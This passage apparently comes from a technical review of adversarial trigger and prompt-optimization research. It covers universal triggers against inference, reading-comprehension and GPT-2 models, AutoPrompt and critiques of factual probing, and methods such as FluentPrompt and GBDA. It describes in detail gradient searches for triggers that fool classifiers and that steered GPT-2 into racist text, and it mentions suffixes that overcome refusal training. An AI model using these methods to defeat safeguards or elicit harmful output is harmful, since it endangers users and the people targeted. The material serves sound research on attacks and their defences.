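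SNLI's artifacts remain a problem for models built after 2019. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists *not*, *nobody*, *no* and *never* as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found artifacts in datasets whose sentences were written by language models.

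### Planting an answer in a paragraph

In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model answers a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by marking a span of its text. Wallace and colleagues put a trigger containing a false answer in front of the paragraph, such as *new york* for "where" questions or *january 2014* for "when" questions. The search kept this answer fixed and optimized the words around it. Each trigger had to work for every paragraph and every question of one type, and an attack counted as a success only if the model marked exactly the planted answer.

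Against a model called BiDAF, the triggers succeeded on 48.3% of "who" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 46.7% of "where" questions, but only 31.6% of "why" questions. Some of this success came from the planted answer. Alone, it succeeded on 28.6% of "when" questions, 13.8% of "who" questions and 16.9% of "where" questions. The surrounding words also worked with other answers. When *los angeles* replaced *new york*, the "where" trigger succeeded 49.2% of the time, although the search had never optimized it for that city.

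Wallace and colleagues traced much of this to a known shortcut. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) point out that if a paragraph contains only one date, a model can answer a "when" question from the word "when" alone. A trigger can exploit this shortcut by putting an answer of the right type in a prominent place. To test this, Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions, and on 96% of "why" questions.

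That test slightly favors the trigger, because the word "When?" alone gives the model no reason to prefer the true date over the planted one. With full questions the triggers failed more than half the time, so BiDAF must use more than the question word. Sugawara and colleagues' own results support this. Their BiDAF model found the exact answer to 67.9% of full questions, 30.7% when given only the first four tokens, and 7.0% when given only the first.

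Word associations explain less here than in SNLI. *Because* is the word most typical of the text just before the answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But *how* appears in the "who" triggers and never occurs within four tokens before a real answer to a "who" question. Wallace and colleagues also built triggers at random from the ten most typical words. The best of 20 attempts reached 25.5% on "who" questions, but on "when" and "where" questions it was at most three points better than the bare answer. Word order also mattered, which neither type matching nor word association explains. Shuffling the words around the answer cut the average success of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7%, while the "where" trigger fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

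### Steering GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues' last target was GPT-2, which they wanted to write racist text. A good language model continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger could make it produce one exact sentence after every input. To elicit racist content in general, they wrote 30 short target statements and searched for a six-token trigger that made all of them more probable. Leaving user inputs out of the optimization simplified it and gave similar results.

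They ran the search on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Of 100 texts the model wrote after the trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger worked on the version with 345 million parameters, where the count was 58. The trigger includes the name of a group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only two of 100 texts. There was no user input between the trigger and any of these texts, so the counts don't measure how universal the trigger was. The paper offers only a few examples as evidence of that.

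GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the trigger only had to steer it toward a kind of text it could already write. The universal suffixes that Zou and colleagues later optimized for chat models had to overcome refusal training.

Success on GPT-2 also depends heavily on the topic and on luck. In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams searched for triggers that would make the model take a given stance, with 50 runs for each stance. The average trigger succeeded 88% of the time when the targets supported the safety of vaccines, but 17% when they supported the claim that the Earth is flat. The best flat-Earth trigger succeeded 75% of the time. A published trigger may therefore be far better than a typical one, and an attacker can repeat the search and keep the best result.

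It is less clear why the GPT-2 triggers work, because there are no labels that their words could indicate. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that triggers lie close to their target texts in the model's embedding space, and suggests that the model processes the apparent gibberish as if it were meaningful text on the same subject. The evidence comes from projecting the vectors to a few dimensions, which the paper acknowledges may give an incomplete picture.

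### Transfer, and searching with two models

A trigger may fail to transfer to another model, because the search also exploits quirks of the model it runs on. One remedy is to search on an ensemble of several models, averaging their gradients just as the search already averages over inputs. A token then ranks highly only if it looks useful across the models. Wallace and colleagues found their SNLI triggers this way, using ESIM and DA together, and tested them on a third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words. The trigger *nobody* cut this model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%.

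For SQuAD, the ensemble was two BiDAF models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The table gives success rates in percent, including those for the planted answer with no words around it. The search did not use any of the last three models.

| Question | Trigger | BiDAF | QANet (different architecture) | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
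| Who | Answer only | 13.8 | 14.5 | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Who | From one model | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Who | From two models | 34.4 | 28.9 | 7.3 | 33.5 |
| When | Answer only | 28.6 | 19.2 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| When | From one model | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| When | From two models | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| Where | Answer only | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Where | From one model | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
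| Where | From two models | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |

Adding the second model improved seven of the nine transfer results but made the trigger less effective on the original BiDAF. For "why" questions, both searches returned the same trigger. The gains were uneven. One result rose from 5.9% to 30.7%, and another from 18.0% to 18.4%. The "when" results also look better than they are, because on the ELMo version the trigger from two models did slightly worse than the planted date alone.

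Removing tokens from a trigger always weakened it on BiDAF but sometimes strengthened it on other models, another sign that the search had fitted BiDAF too closely. The best shortened "why" trigger succeeded on 72.9% of questions against the ELMo version, up from 49.7% for the full trigger. But Wallace and colleagues found it by querying that model repeatedly, so the result isn't pure transfer.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied how attacks transfer among 63 classifiers. Their attacks replaced words in individual texts, so the results may not carry over fully to triggers. They also found that attacks on a small ensemble transferred much better than attacks on one model. Whether two models split text into tokens the same way mattered most, ahead of their architecture and size, which suggests that an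 ensemble should mix tokenizers. The two BiDAF models used the same tokenizer. Models pretrained on large amounts of text were also harder to fool. Adversarial examples made on one kind of recurrent network fooled other networks of that kind 44.8% of the time, but fooled BERT and its relatives only 19.0% of the time.

### Triggers that look like English

A simple filter for rare words might catch a gibberish trigger before it reached the classifier. Song and colleagues point out that the words in one of the sentiment triggers appeared an average of 14 times in the training data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews.

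Song and colleagues searched among phrases instead of tokens. They used a neural network that turns a vector of random numbers into a short piece of English. They adjusted the vector along the gradient to raise the classifier's loss, but kept it within a fixed distance of its starting point because the network produces poor English when the vector moves too far. After running this search from 256 starting points, they chose the trigger with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and high probability under GPT-2.

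The readable triggers were somewhat weaker. With eight words, they cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%, while the method of Wallace and colleagues cut it to 15.51%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 82.57% to 8.55% with the readable triggers and to 2.85% with the other method. When crowd workers compared the two kinds of trigger, they picked the readable one as more natural in 78% of judgments. When they saw one text at a time, they called it natural in 44% of judgments if it began with a readable trigger, 23% if it began with a gibberish one and 83% if it had no trigger. Readable triggers are thus harder to detect, but about half the judgments still called them unnatural.

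An easier step is to ban word fragments and special symbols from the search. Xu and colleagues did this for their terms-of-service triggers, which became slightly less effective. In a test with 19 people, readers were also slower and less accurate at finding the restricted triggers.

Readable words can change what the text means, a problem HotFlip also had with words. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes attacks on a fact-checking model in which the triggers altered claims so much that the attacker's target label became the correct one. To avoid this, *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (2020) used GPT-2 to write entirely new claims around the trigger words and kept only those that still had the intended label. The fact checker did 23.8% worse on these claims than on the original ones, according to *Machine Understanding of Scientific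 Language* (2025).

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, pursued the same aim with fewer changes to the original search. They kept only candidates that fit common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalized phrases that are improbable under GPT-2. Their triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%. But they let the search use sentiment words, and the resulting phrases were open insults to the film, so a classifier that labels such a review negative is not clearly wrong. Sentiment words also make the task easy. Before the readability constraints were added, the best random trigger already cut accuracy to 11%, and the gradient search lowered it by only about three more points.

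Arockiaraj and colleagues also used triggers for adversarial training, generating new ones after each round and adding them to the training reviews. After 100 rounds, accuracy on negative reviews under attack had risen from 3% to 49%, and accuracy without a trigger had risen slightly. As with HotFlip, the defense helped but did not stop the attack.

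## How did an attack become a way to find out what a model knows?

The search for universal triggers makes a chosen output more probable, and that output can be a correct one. In AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues chose the correct answer, to find out what a language model learns in pretraining, when it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Two of them, Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh, had also worked on universal triggers.

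Ordinary methods make it hard to measure what a model learned in pretraining. Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on labelled examples. If the fine-tuned model classifies film reviews well, it may have learned about sentiment from those examples rather than in pretraining. Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal vectors, but the probe itself may have learned the task. A prompt avoids this problem because it adds no trained weights. But writing one by hand takes guesswork, and a badly worded prompt can fail to draw out what the model knows.

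### From labelled examples to a prompt

For sentiment, AutoPrompt's template consists of the review, a trigger of three to six tokens, and a blank. The trigger tokens also start as blanks. Each label has a set of words, called label tokens, and the label's probability is the sum of their probabilities.

For facts, the label token is simply the answer. For sentiment, AutoPrompt chooses the label tokens itself. It first trains a simple classifier to predict the label from $h$, the vector that the model computes at the blank. The classifier learns a vector $u_y$ and an offset $\beta_y$ for each label $y$, and gives the label a probability proportional to

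$$\exp(h \cdot u_y + \beta_y).$$

The language model scores words in much the same way, by multiplying $h$ with a vector for each word, called its output embedding. AutoPrompt therefore puts each word's output embedding into the classifier in place of $h$, and takes the words with the highest probability for a label as its label tokens. For RoBERTa, the positive tokens included *marvelous* and the word piece *philanthrop*, and the negative tokens included *worse* and *incompetence*. Using three tokens per label instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the trigger's length hardly mattered.

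The search for the trigger then repeats these steps, each time replacing the token at one position:

1. On one batch of labelled examples, compute the gradient of the log probability of the correct label $y$, given the prompt $x$, with respect to the embedding $e_j$ at position $j$. Score every token $w$ in the vocabulary by $e_w^\top \nabla_{e_j} \log p(y \mid x)$, where $e_w$ is its embedding, and keep the $k$ best as the candidate set. In the experiments, $k$ was between 10 and 100.
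2. On a second batch, try each candidate in the prompt, compute the true probability of the correct labels, and keep the best candidate. This takes $k$ forward passes.
3. Measure the new prompt on held-out development data.

AutoPrompt returns the prompt that did best on the development data at any point in the run. The score in the first step is HotFlip's estimate without the term for the current token, which doesn't affect the ranking.

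The second batch guards against choosing tokens that suit the first one by chance. Suppose the average log probability of the correct label is −0.70, and ranking on the first batch puts the candidates in the order *plot*, *scene*, *lamp*. If the average on the second batch is −0.75 with *plot*, −0.66 with *scene* and −0.51 with *lamp*, the search keeps *lamp*.

### Sentiment and entailment

Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. For comparison, they wrote one prompt by hand before running the search. This prompt added *this movie was* and a blank to each sentence, with *fantastic* and *terrible* as label tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

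| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| Probe on internal vectors | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5 | 96.7 |

RoBERTa's best trigger was *atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally*. With it, the model classified sentiment well without any change to its weights. It is less certain how much the search added, because the trigger was compared with only one hand-written prompt. Deng, Wang and colleagues later got 89.0% accuracy from RoBERTa with written instructions (*RLPrompt*, 2022), which would close more than half of the gap between the hand-written prompt and the trigger.

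On a version of the sentence-pair dataset SICK-E with equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs, RoBERTa reached 69.3% accuracy with AutoPrompt, compared with 49.4% for the probe and 33.3% for guessing. The model was most reliable on contradictions, and the label tokens for that class included *Nobody* and *nor*. Shin and colleagues suggest that contradiction may be easier to express in single words. It may also be easier to detect, since one of their examples pairs a sentence about two dogs with one that begins "There is no dog", where the word *no* is a strong clue.

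On two other datasets, one of paraphrases and one of entailments, neither hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance. Shin and colleagues did not conclude that BERT knows nothing about paraphrase, because the prompts may have been bad.

### Asking for facts

Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA in 2019 to measure how many facts a language model contains. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Each relation has a template that turns its facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and the model is correct if its most probable word for the blank is the object. Precision-at-1 is the share of facts the model gets right. Shin and colleagues used a part of LAMA that has 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each.

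They searched for one trigger per relation, using up to 1,000 facts that were not in the test set. To keep the search from putting common answers into the prompt, they banned proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data. BERT's precision was 43.3% with seven trigger tokens and 42.9% with five. It was 31.1% with the hand-written templates and 34.1% with the best earlier set of single prompts, which Jiang and colleagues had collected by mining Wikipedia and paraphrasing.

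The gains were largest where the hand-written template was poor. The template for citizenship, "X is Y citizen", scored 0%. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021), BERT completed it for the Norwegian Jens Evensen with *Danish*, an adjective, but LAMA accepts only the name of a country. AutoPrompt's trigger, which scored 46.7%, ended in *internationally representing*, which calls for a country. For place of birth, where "X was born in Y" is already clear, AutoPrompt scored 19.9% and the hand-written template 21.1%.

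### Sentences with false facts

In another experiment, the prompt also contained a sentence that stated the fact, so BERT could find the answer by reading. Its precision with AutoPrompt was 90.73%, compared with 76.55% for the mined prompts and 57.95% for a 2017 system trained to extract relations from text. Shin and colleagues then replaced the correct object in each sentence with a different, random one and counted the replacement as the right answer. BERT's precision with AutoPrompt fell to 56.43%, while the 2017 system scored 58.81%.

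A model that only copied answers from the sentence would have scored about the same on true and falsified sentences, as the trained system did. BERT's score dropped, so many of its correct answers on the true sentences must not have been copied. When a falsified sentence put the guitarist Alex Lifeson in Aerosmith instead of Rush, RoBERTa answered *Kiss*. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to BERT's factual knowledge, but good guessing would also produce a drop, because a false sentence contradicts plausible guesses as well as remembered facts. They also searched for new prompts on the falsified data, which could have favored prompts that make the model copy from the sentence, so the drop might have been larger with the original prompts.

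### Is the score a lower bound?

Shin and colleagues, like Petroni and colleagues before them, treat such scores as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains. If any prompt brings out a fact, the model must contain it, but a model that fails with one prompt may still produce the fact with another. On this view, AutoPrompt's higher score means that BERT contains more facts than earlier estimates suggested.

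The argument depends on the prompt supplying no facts. Zhong and colleagues found that the training facts help to predict the test facts, even when the two sets don't overlap. Always giving a relation's most common training answer was right for 17.3% of LAMA. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name, without any language model, reached 24.6%. It could learn, for instance, that organizations with "football" in their names tend to be members of FIFA.

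To test whether a prompt can exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues used networks that had lost what they learned in pretraining. In one control, they gave all of BERT's parameters random values, so any correct answer had to come from the optimized prompt. AutoPrompt got 0%. Their own method, OptiPrompt, which optimizes vectors instead of tokens, got 19.9% on a slightly reduced test set. In a milder control, they randomized only the embeddings. AutoPrompt then found a prompt that gave the right continent for 57.5% of places. All of these correct answers were *Antarctica*, which was the right answer for 72% of the places tested.

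AutoPrompt's prompts could still be supplying answers despite the 0%, because a random network is much harder to steer than a trained one. On the trained BERT, the prompts for six relations produced the most common answer in their training data more than 95% of the time. The prompt for "position held" produced *bishop* for every person in the test. Banning the answers from the trigger was not enough, because other words can point to them.

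A rough calculation explains why so short a prompt can do this. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 30,000 conveys about 15 bits of information, so five tokens convey about 74. That is far too little to store hundreds of separate facts, but naming one common answer takes only about 15 bits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested GPT-2 for grammatical and other linguistic properties, argues that a prompt has much less room to learn the task than an ordinary probe. That limit is less of a safeguard with LAMA, because many of its relations take very little learning.

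Zhong and colleagues then labeled each test fact easy if the simple classifier, or a fine-tuned BERT with random embeddings or random parameters, could predict it from the training facts, and hard otherwise. The table gives precision in percent.

| Prompt | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts | All 34,039 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Mined or paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
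| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. For athletes' playing positions, it got 100% of the easy facts and none of the hard ones, because its prompt nearly always produced *midfielder*.

This is strong evidence that most of AutoPrompt's gain on LAMA came from answer patterns, but it doesn't show that all of it did. BERT may know an easy fact that it could also guess. As Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, some hard facts may also be predictable in ways that their classifiers missed. The average gain on hard facts was small, but results varied widely between relations. On citizenship, AutoPrompt got 43.1% of the hard facts and the hand-written template got 0%, so the search did repair a bad question there. On capitals (given the city, name the territory), accuracy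 on hard facts fell from 73.7% with the template to 56.0% with AutoPrompt.

### Later replies

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) made a broader criticism that also applies to hand-written prompts. They built a second dataset with the same relations as LAMA, but with every answer to a relation equally common. The distribution of BERT's answers hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers made up 52% of its predictions on the new dataset, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the facts. With hand-written prompts, precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5%. The new dataset may also contain more obscure facts, which would account for some of the drop.

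Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving queries like "... was born in ...", and compared BERT's answers with the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. The mined prompts and AutoPrompt's matched that distribution better than the hand-written ones and also scored higher. Cao and colleagues call this overfitting. Their clearest case is work location, where "X was born in Y" scored 40% and "X used to work in Y" only 11%. But a closer match isn't always a sign of overfitting, because a prompt that makes clear the answer should be a city will also match a list of cities better.

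*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) describes a puzzle that the same problem may partly explain. On OPT-1.3b, an autoregressive model, AutoPrompt's jumbled prompts averaged 46.1% on LAMA relations, while human prompts averaged 28.8%. The paper's example of a successful prompt, for the continent relation, contains the word *Antarctica*. We don't need a special account of how the model reads gibberish to explain why a prompt containing the most common answer succeeds. But this can't explain everything the paper found, since machine-made prompts also activated largely different internal units from human ones.

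Scores can also underestimate what a model knows. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, compared prompts with the same meaning and found that BERT-large's precision in predicting which languages people speak ranged from 3.90% to 65.44%. BERT's answers also changed with the name used for the subject. It gave the capital of "the U.S." as Washington and the capital of "America" as Chicago. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) also found that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals, which supports the original idea that a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

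Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such tests, describes a correction by Wang and colleagues that makes all possible answers equally probable when the prompt has no subject. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) replaces the worded prompt with many example facts. But examples can also steer the model's guesses. In the 2021 study by Cao and colleagues, examples mainly helped BERT recognize the type of answer, not pick the right one within that type.

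Some of the disagreement is about what "know" means. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context, and as known only if the model answers correctly however the question is phrased, including when it is reversed. An optimized prompt could at most show that a fact is encoded, and only after controls like those of Zhong and colleagues have ruled out guessing, so a higher LAMA score doesn't by itself show that a model contains more facts.

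### Labelled data, odd prompts and brittleness

Shin and colleagues name several limits of their method. Unlike a hand-written prompt, it needs labelled examples. When one label dominates those examples, the search often just makes that label more probable, though rebalancing the data can help. The prompts it finds are hard to interpret, and the greedy search can be brittle.

Later tests support this. Deng and colleagues got 75.0% on SST-2 with AutoPrompt using only 16 training examples per class, far below the 91.4% that Shin and colleagues reported with the standard training set. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) used 200 examples on MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs with three labels, and got 37.7%, little better than guessing. On a smaller dataset, shuffling the trigger tokens cut AutoPrompt's accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%.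 Shuffling a hand-written prompt cut accuracy by only about two points, but that model had also been fine-tuned, which probably made it less sensitive to the wording.

However, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found in *Evil twins are not that evil* that the last token of these prompts is often intelligible and strongly affects the output, as in *internationally representing*. A small share of the earlier tokens could be removed without loss. They are probably there only because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions.

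A prompt found on one model often does poorly on another. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran AutoPrompt on 15 models. Prompts found on BERT scored 50.1% on BERT itself, 32.3% on a RoBERTa of similar size and 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2. To improve transfer, they tried using two models in the search, one to generate candidates and the other to select among them. Prompts found with BERT and Google's T5 averaged 29.5% over all 15 models, compared with 26.9% for those found with BERT alone, but some other pairs did worse than a single model.

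Shin and colleagues had expected their method to extend easily to autoregressive models. In the 15-model study, however, it reached only 11% to 19% on the four GPT-2 models even when the search ran on the model being tested. Always giving each relation's most common answer would have scored 26.9%. On the two largest, AutoPrompt did worse than the hand-written prompts. (It later served as a baseline for both ARCA and GCG, which target autoregressive models.)

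### Searching without gradients

AutoPrompt also needs white-box access, which companies don't give when they offer a model only through an online interface. Two methods from 2022 don't need it. *GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) starts from an instruction written for people and repeatedly deletes, swaps or paraphrases phrases, or restores deleted ones, keeping an edit if it improves the score on 100 labelled examples. This raised average accuracy on eight tasks by 2.36 to 9.36 points, depending on the model. *RLPrompt* (Deng and colleagues, 2022) trains a small network to write the prompt token by token and rewards it when the target model gives the right answers. With 16 examples per class on SST-2, RLPrompt reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for GrIPS and 82.8% for a hand-written prompt. Neither method reliably produced sensible text. One GrIPS edit removed the names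 of the two categories from an instruction for classifying tweets, and accuracy rose. RLPrompt's best prompts were mostly gibberish, and forcing them to be fluent made them less effective, so strange prompts are not just a by-product of searching with gradients.

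## Can a prompt be optimized as continuous numbers and turned back into tokens?

A search can update the prompt's embeddings by gradient descent and convert the result into text, instead of using the gradient only to rank replacement tokens. Methods that do this differ mainly in when they convert the embeddings into text.

### Converting after every step

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an early attack that used only the signs of the gradient. Its target was a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For the word at a given position, the attack took the sign of the gradient along each of the 128 embedding coordinates. It then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose difference from the current word had the most similar signs. Changing about nine words in an average review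 of 71 fooled the network on all 2,000 reviews in its training set. But the replacements could change a review's meaning. In one example, the attack made a negative review look positive by replacing the opening *I* with *Excellent*. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with several others and rated its success rate as low.

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, took an actual gradient step. They moved each trigger word's embedding along the gradient, then replaced the word with the one whose embedding was closest in direction to the moved embedding. Their triggers, like those of Wallace and colleagues, had to work on every input. One word in front of each news item cut a classifier's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%, and five words cut it to about 25%, the level of guessing. One word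 still left a classifier that read the text in both directions at 89.1% accuracy, but three words cut that to 28.5%.

A little algebra shows how projecting to the nearest token is related to HotFlip's linear estimate, which Wallace and colleagues found to converge faster. Let $e$ be the current token's embedding, $g$ the gradient of the loss there, and $\eta$ the step size. Projection returns the token whose embedding $e'$ is closest to $e - \eta g$, and the squared distance expands to

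$$\|e' - (e - \eta g)\|^2 = \|e' - e\|^2 + 2\eta\,(e' - e)^\top g + \eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every token. Dividing the other two by $2\eta$ shows that projection chooses the token with the lowest value of

$$(e' - e)^\top g + \frac{\|e' - e\|^2}{2\eta} .$$

This is HotFlip's estimate plus a penalty for distance. Keeping the current token always scores 0, so the token changes only if another token's estimated improvement exceeds its penalty. The penalty shrinks as the step size grows. If the step is too small, the token doesn't change, and if it is very large, projection picks the token that HotFlip ranks first.

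In the earlier example, the estimate for replacing *film* with *lamp* was −3.7, and the squared distance between their embeddings is 2.74. The step size must therefore exceed 2.74 / 7.4, or about 0.37, for projection to return *lamp*. With a step size of 0.1, the penalty is 13.7 and the prompt stays at *film*. If the search then uses the same data, it computes the same gradient and returns to *film* again.

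Penalizing distance is reasonable, because the estimate is less reliable for distant tokens. But the penalty's strength depends on a step size that someone has to guess, and these searches accept the winning token without checking its true loss.

*Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) describes this loop and a way to escape it. The attack keeps a list of every sentence it has produced. If projection gives a sentence already on the list, the attack continues from the unprojected vectors, so small steps add up until projection gives a new sentence.

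### FluentPrompt: noise and readable prompts

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, also projected after every step, but they wanted prompts that people could read and learn from. Their method, FluentPrompt, adds random noise to each step:

$$e^{(i)} = \text{Proj}\big[\,e^{(i-1)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{E}(e^{(i-1)}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta_i}\; z\,\big] .$$

The vector $z$ contains random numbers, and $\beta_i$ sets the amount of noise, which shrinks as the search goes on. The quantity $\mathcal{E}$ is a weighted sum of two losses. The first is the usual loss on the correct label, and the second is the negative log probability of the prompt under the language model, which is lower for prompts that resemble ordinary text.

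Shi and colleagues tested five-token prompts on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). On the film-review dataset SST-2, the model scored 66.5% without a prompt. The best prompt from the same search without noise was gibberish and scored 87.6%, while FluentPrompt's *Kubrick, "The Shining* scored 87.5%. The FluentPrompt prompt had a perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, of 13, compared with more than a million for the gibberish.

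That example is much more readable than a typical result. With ten tokens and the best weight on fluency, the average log perplexity was 9.86, or a perplexity of about 19,000. This is far above the perplexity of ordinary English, but well below the roughly one million reached without the fluency term. The fluency term also raised accuracy from 87.6% to 88.9% on SST-2 and by 11 points on a dataset of Amazon reviews. The noise made the prompts more varied, as intended, but hardly changed their average accuracy.

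Shi and colleagues noticed that many of the good readable prompts for sentiment contained negative words such as *disappointing*, which hinted at why prompts work. A language model tends to favour some label words whatever the input, and these prompts seemed to correct the imbalance. To test this, the researchers gave the model a neutral text, "This is a movie review", and found that it divided its probability more evenly between the labels with effective prompts than with human-written prompts or no prompt. They then searched, without labelled data, for prompts that were balanced in this way and close to the topic. These prompts scored an average of 7 points higher on three tasks than an earlier method that also used no labels.

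### Why not convert only at the end?

Short steps are not a problem for a search that optimizes a soft prompt by ordinary gradient descent, without projection, and looks up the nearest tokens once at the end. But the loss at the final vector may be very different from the loss at the nearest token. Suppose the search for a replacement for *film* stops at (0.4, 0.5), where the loss is 0.50. The nearest token is still *film*, at (1.0, 0.2), with a loss of 2.30, so converting the vector to a token undoes the whole improvement.

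Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that a soft prompt can perform a task well even when the text nearest to it is unrelated to that task. They optimized soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from a chosen text. They used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, some of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random passages from the web and elsewhere, including a line of computer code. On four of the five tasks, the optimized prompts converted back to the chosen text almost word for word, with an average overlap of at least 94%. Their accuracy was within about 2% of what unrestricted soft prompts achieved. On SST-2, for example, it fell from 92.4% to 91.9%.

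Soft prompts tied to a correct description of the task lost about as much accuracy as those tied to irrelevant texts.

Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons. Each token has a whole region of vectors that convert to it, so infinitely many soft prompts correspond to the same text. The prompt also enters the model before the first layer, so the later layers can amplify small differences between vectors in the same region. This effect was stronger in larger models. The loss of accuracy on SST-2 was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest.

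These experiments measured the accuracy of the vectors but did not test the texts they convert to. Still, if the same line of code is the nearest text to good soft prompts for five different tasks, being near a good soft prompt is hardly evidence that a text is a good prompt. A search therefore has to account for real tokens as it runs, which GBDA and PEZ do in different ways.

### GBDA: optimizing probabilities

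Guo and colleagues built GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack) to change a text's label while preserving its meaning. It optimizes a table $\Theta$ rather than embeddings. The table has one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities by exponentiating its entries and dividing each result by their sum. Each row starts with 0 in every entry except the original token's, which is 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives the original token a probability of about 0.77 or 0.98, so the search begins near the original text.

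The aim is a table from which randomly drawn texts fool the classifier. The difficulty is that drawing a token is a discrete choice, so it has no useful gradient. GBDA gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the drawn token at position $i$ with a vector of weights:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)} .$$

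Each $g_{i,j}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ for a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1. If we add this noise to a row of the table and take the token with the largest sum, we pick each token with exactly its softmax probability. The Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces "take the largest" with another softmax, so that gradients can pass through. The temperature $T$ controls how close the result is to a single token.

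Suppose the vocabulary is *good*, *fine* and *bad*:

| | *good* | *fine* | *bad* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the table | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Noise in this draw | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Weights at $T = 1$ | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Weights at $T = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The noise happened to put *fine* ahead. At a temperature of 1, the model receives a blend of all three embeddings, which no real text could produce. At 0.1, it receives almost exactly the embedding of *fine*. A low temperature makes the loss more realistic but the gradient erratic, close to zero in most draws and very large in a few.

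GBDA lowers the sum of three terms, averaged over such draws:

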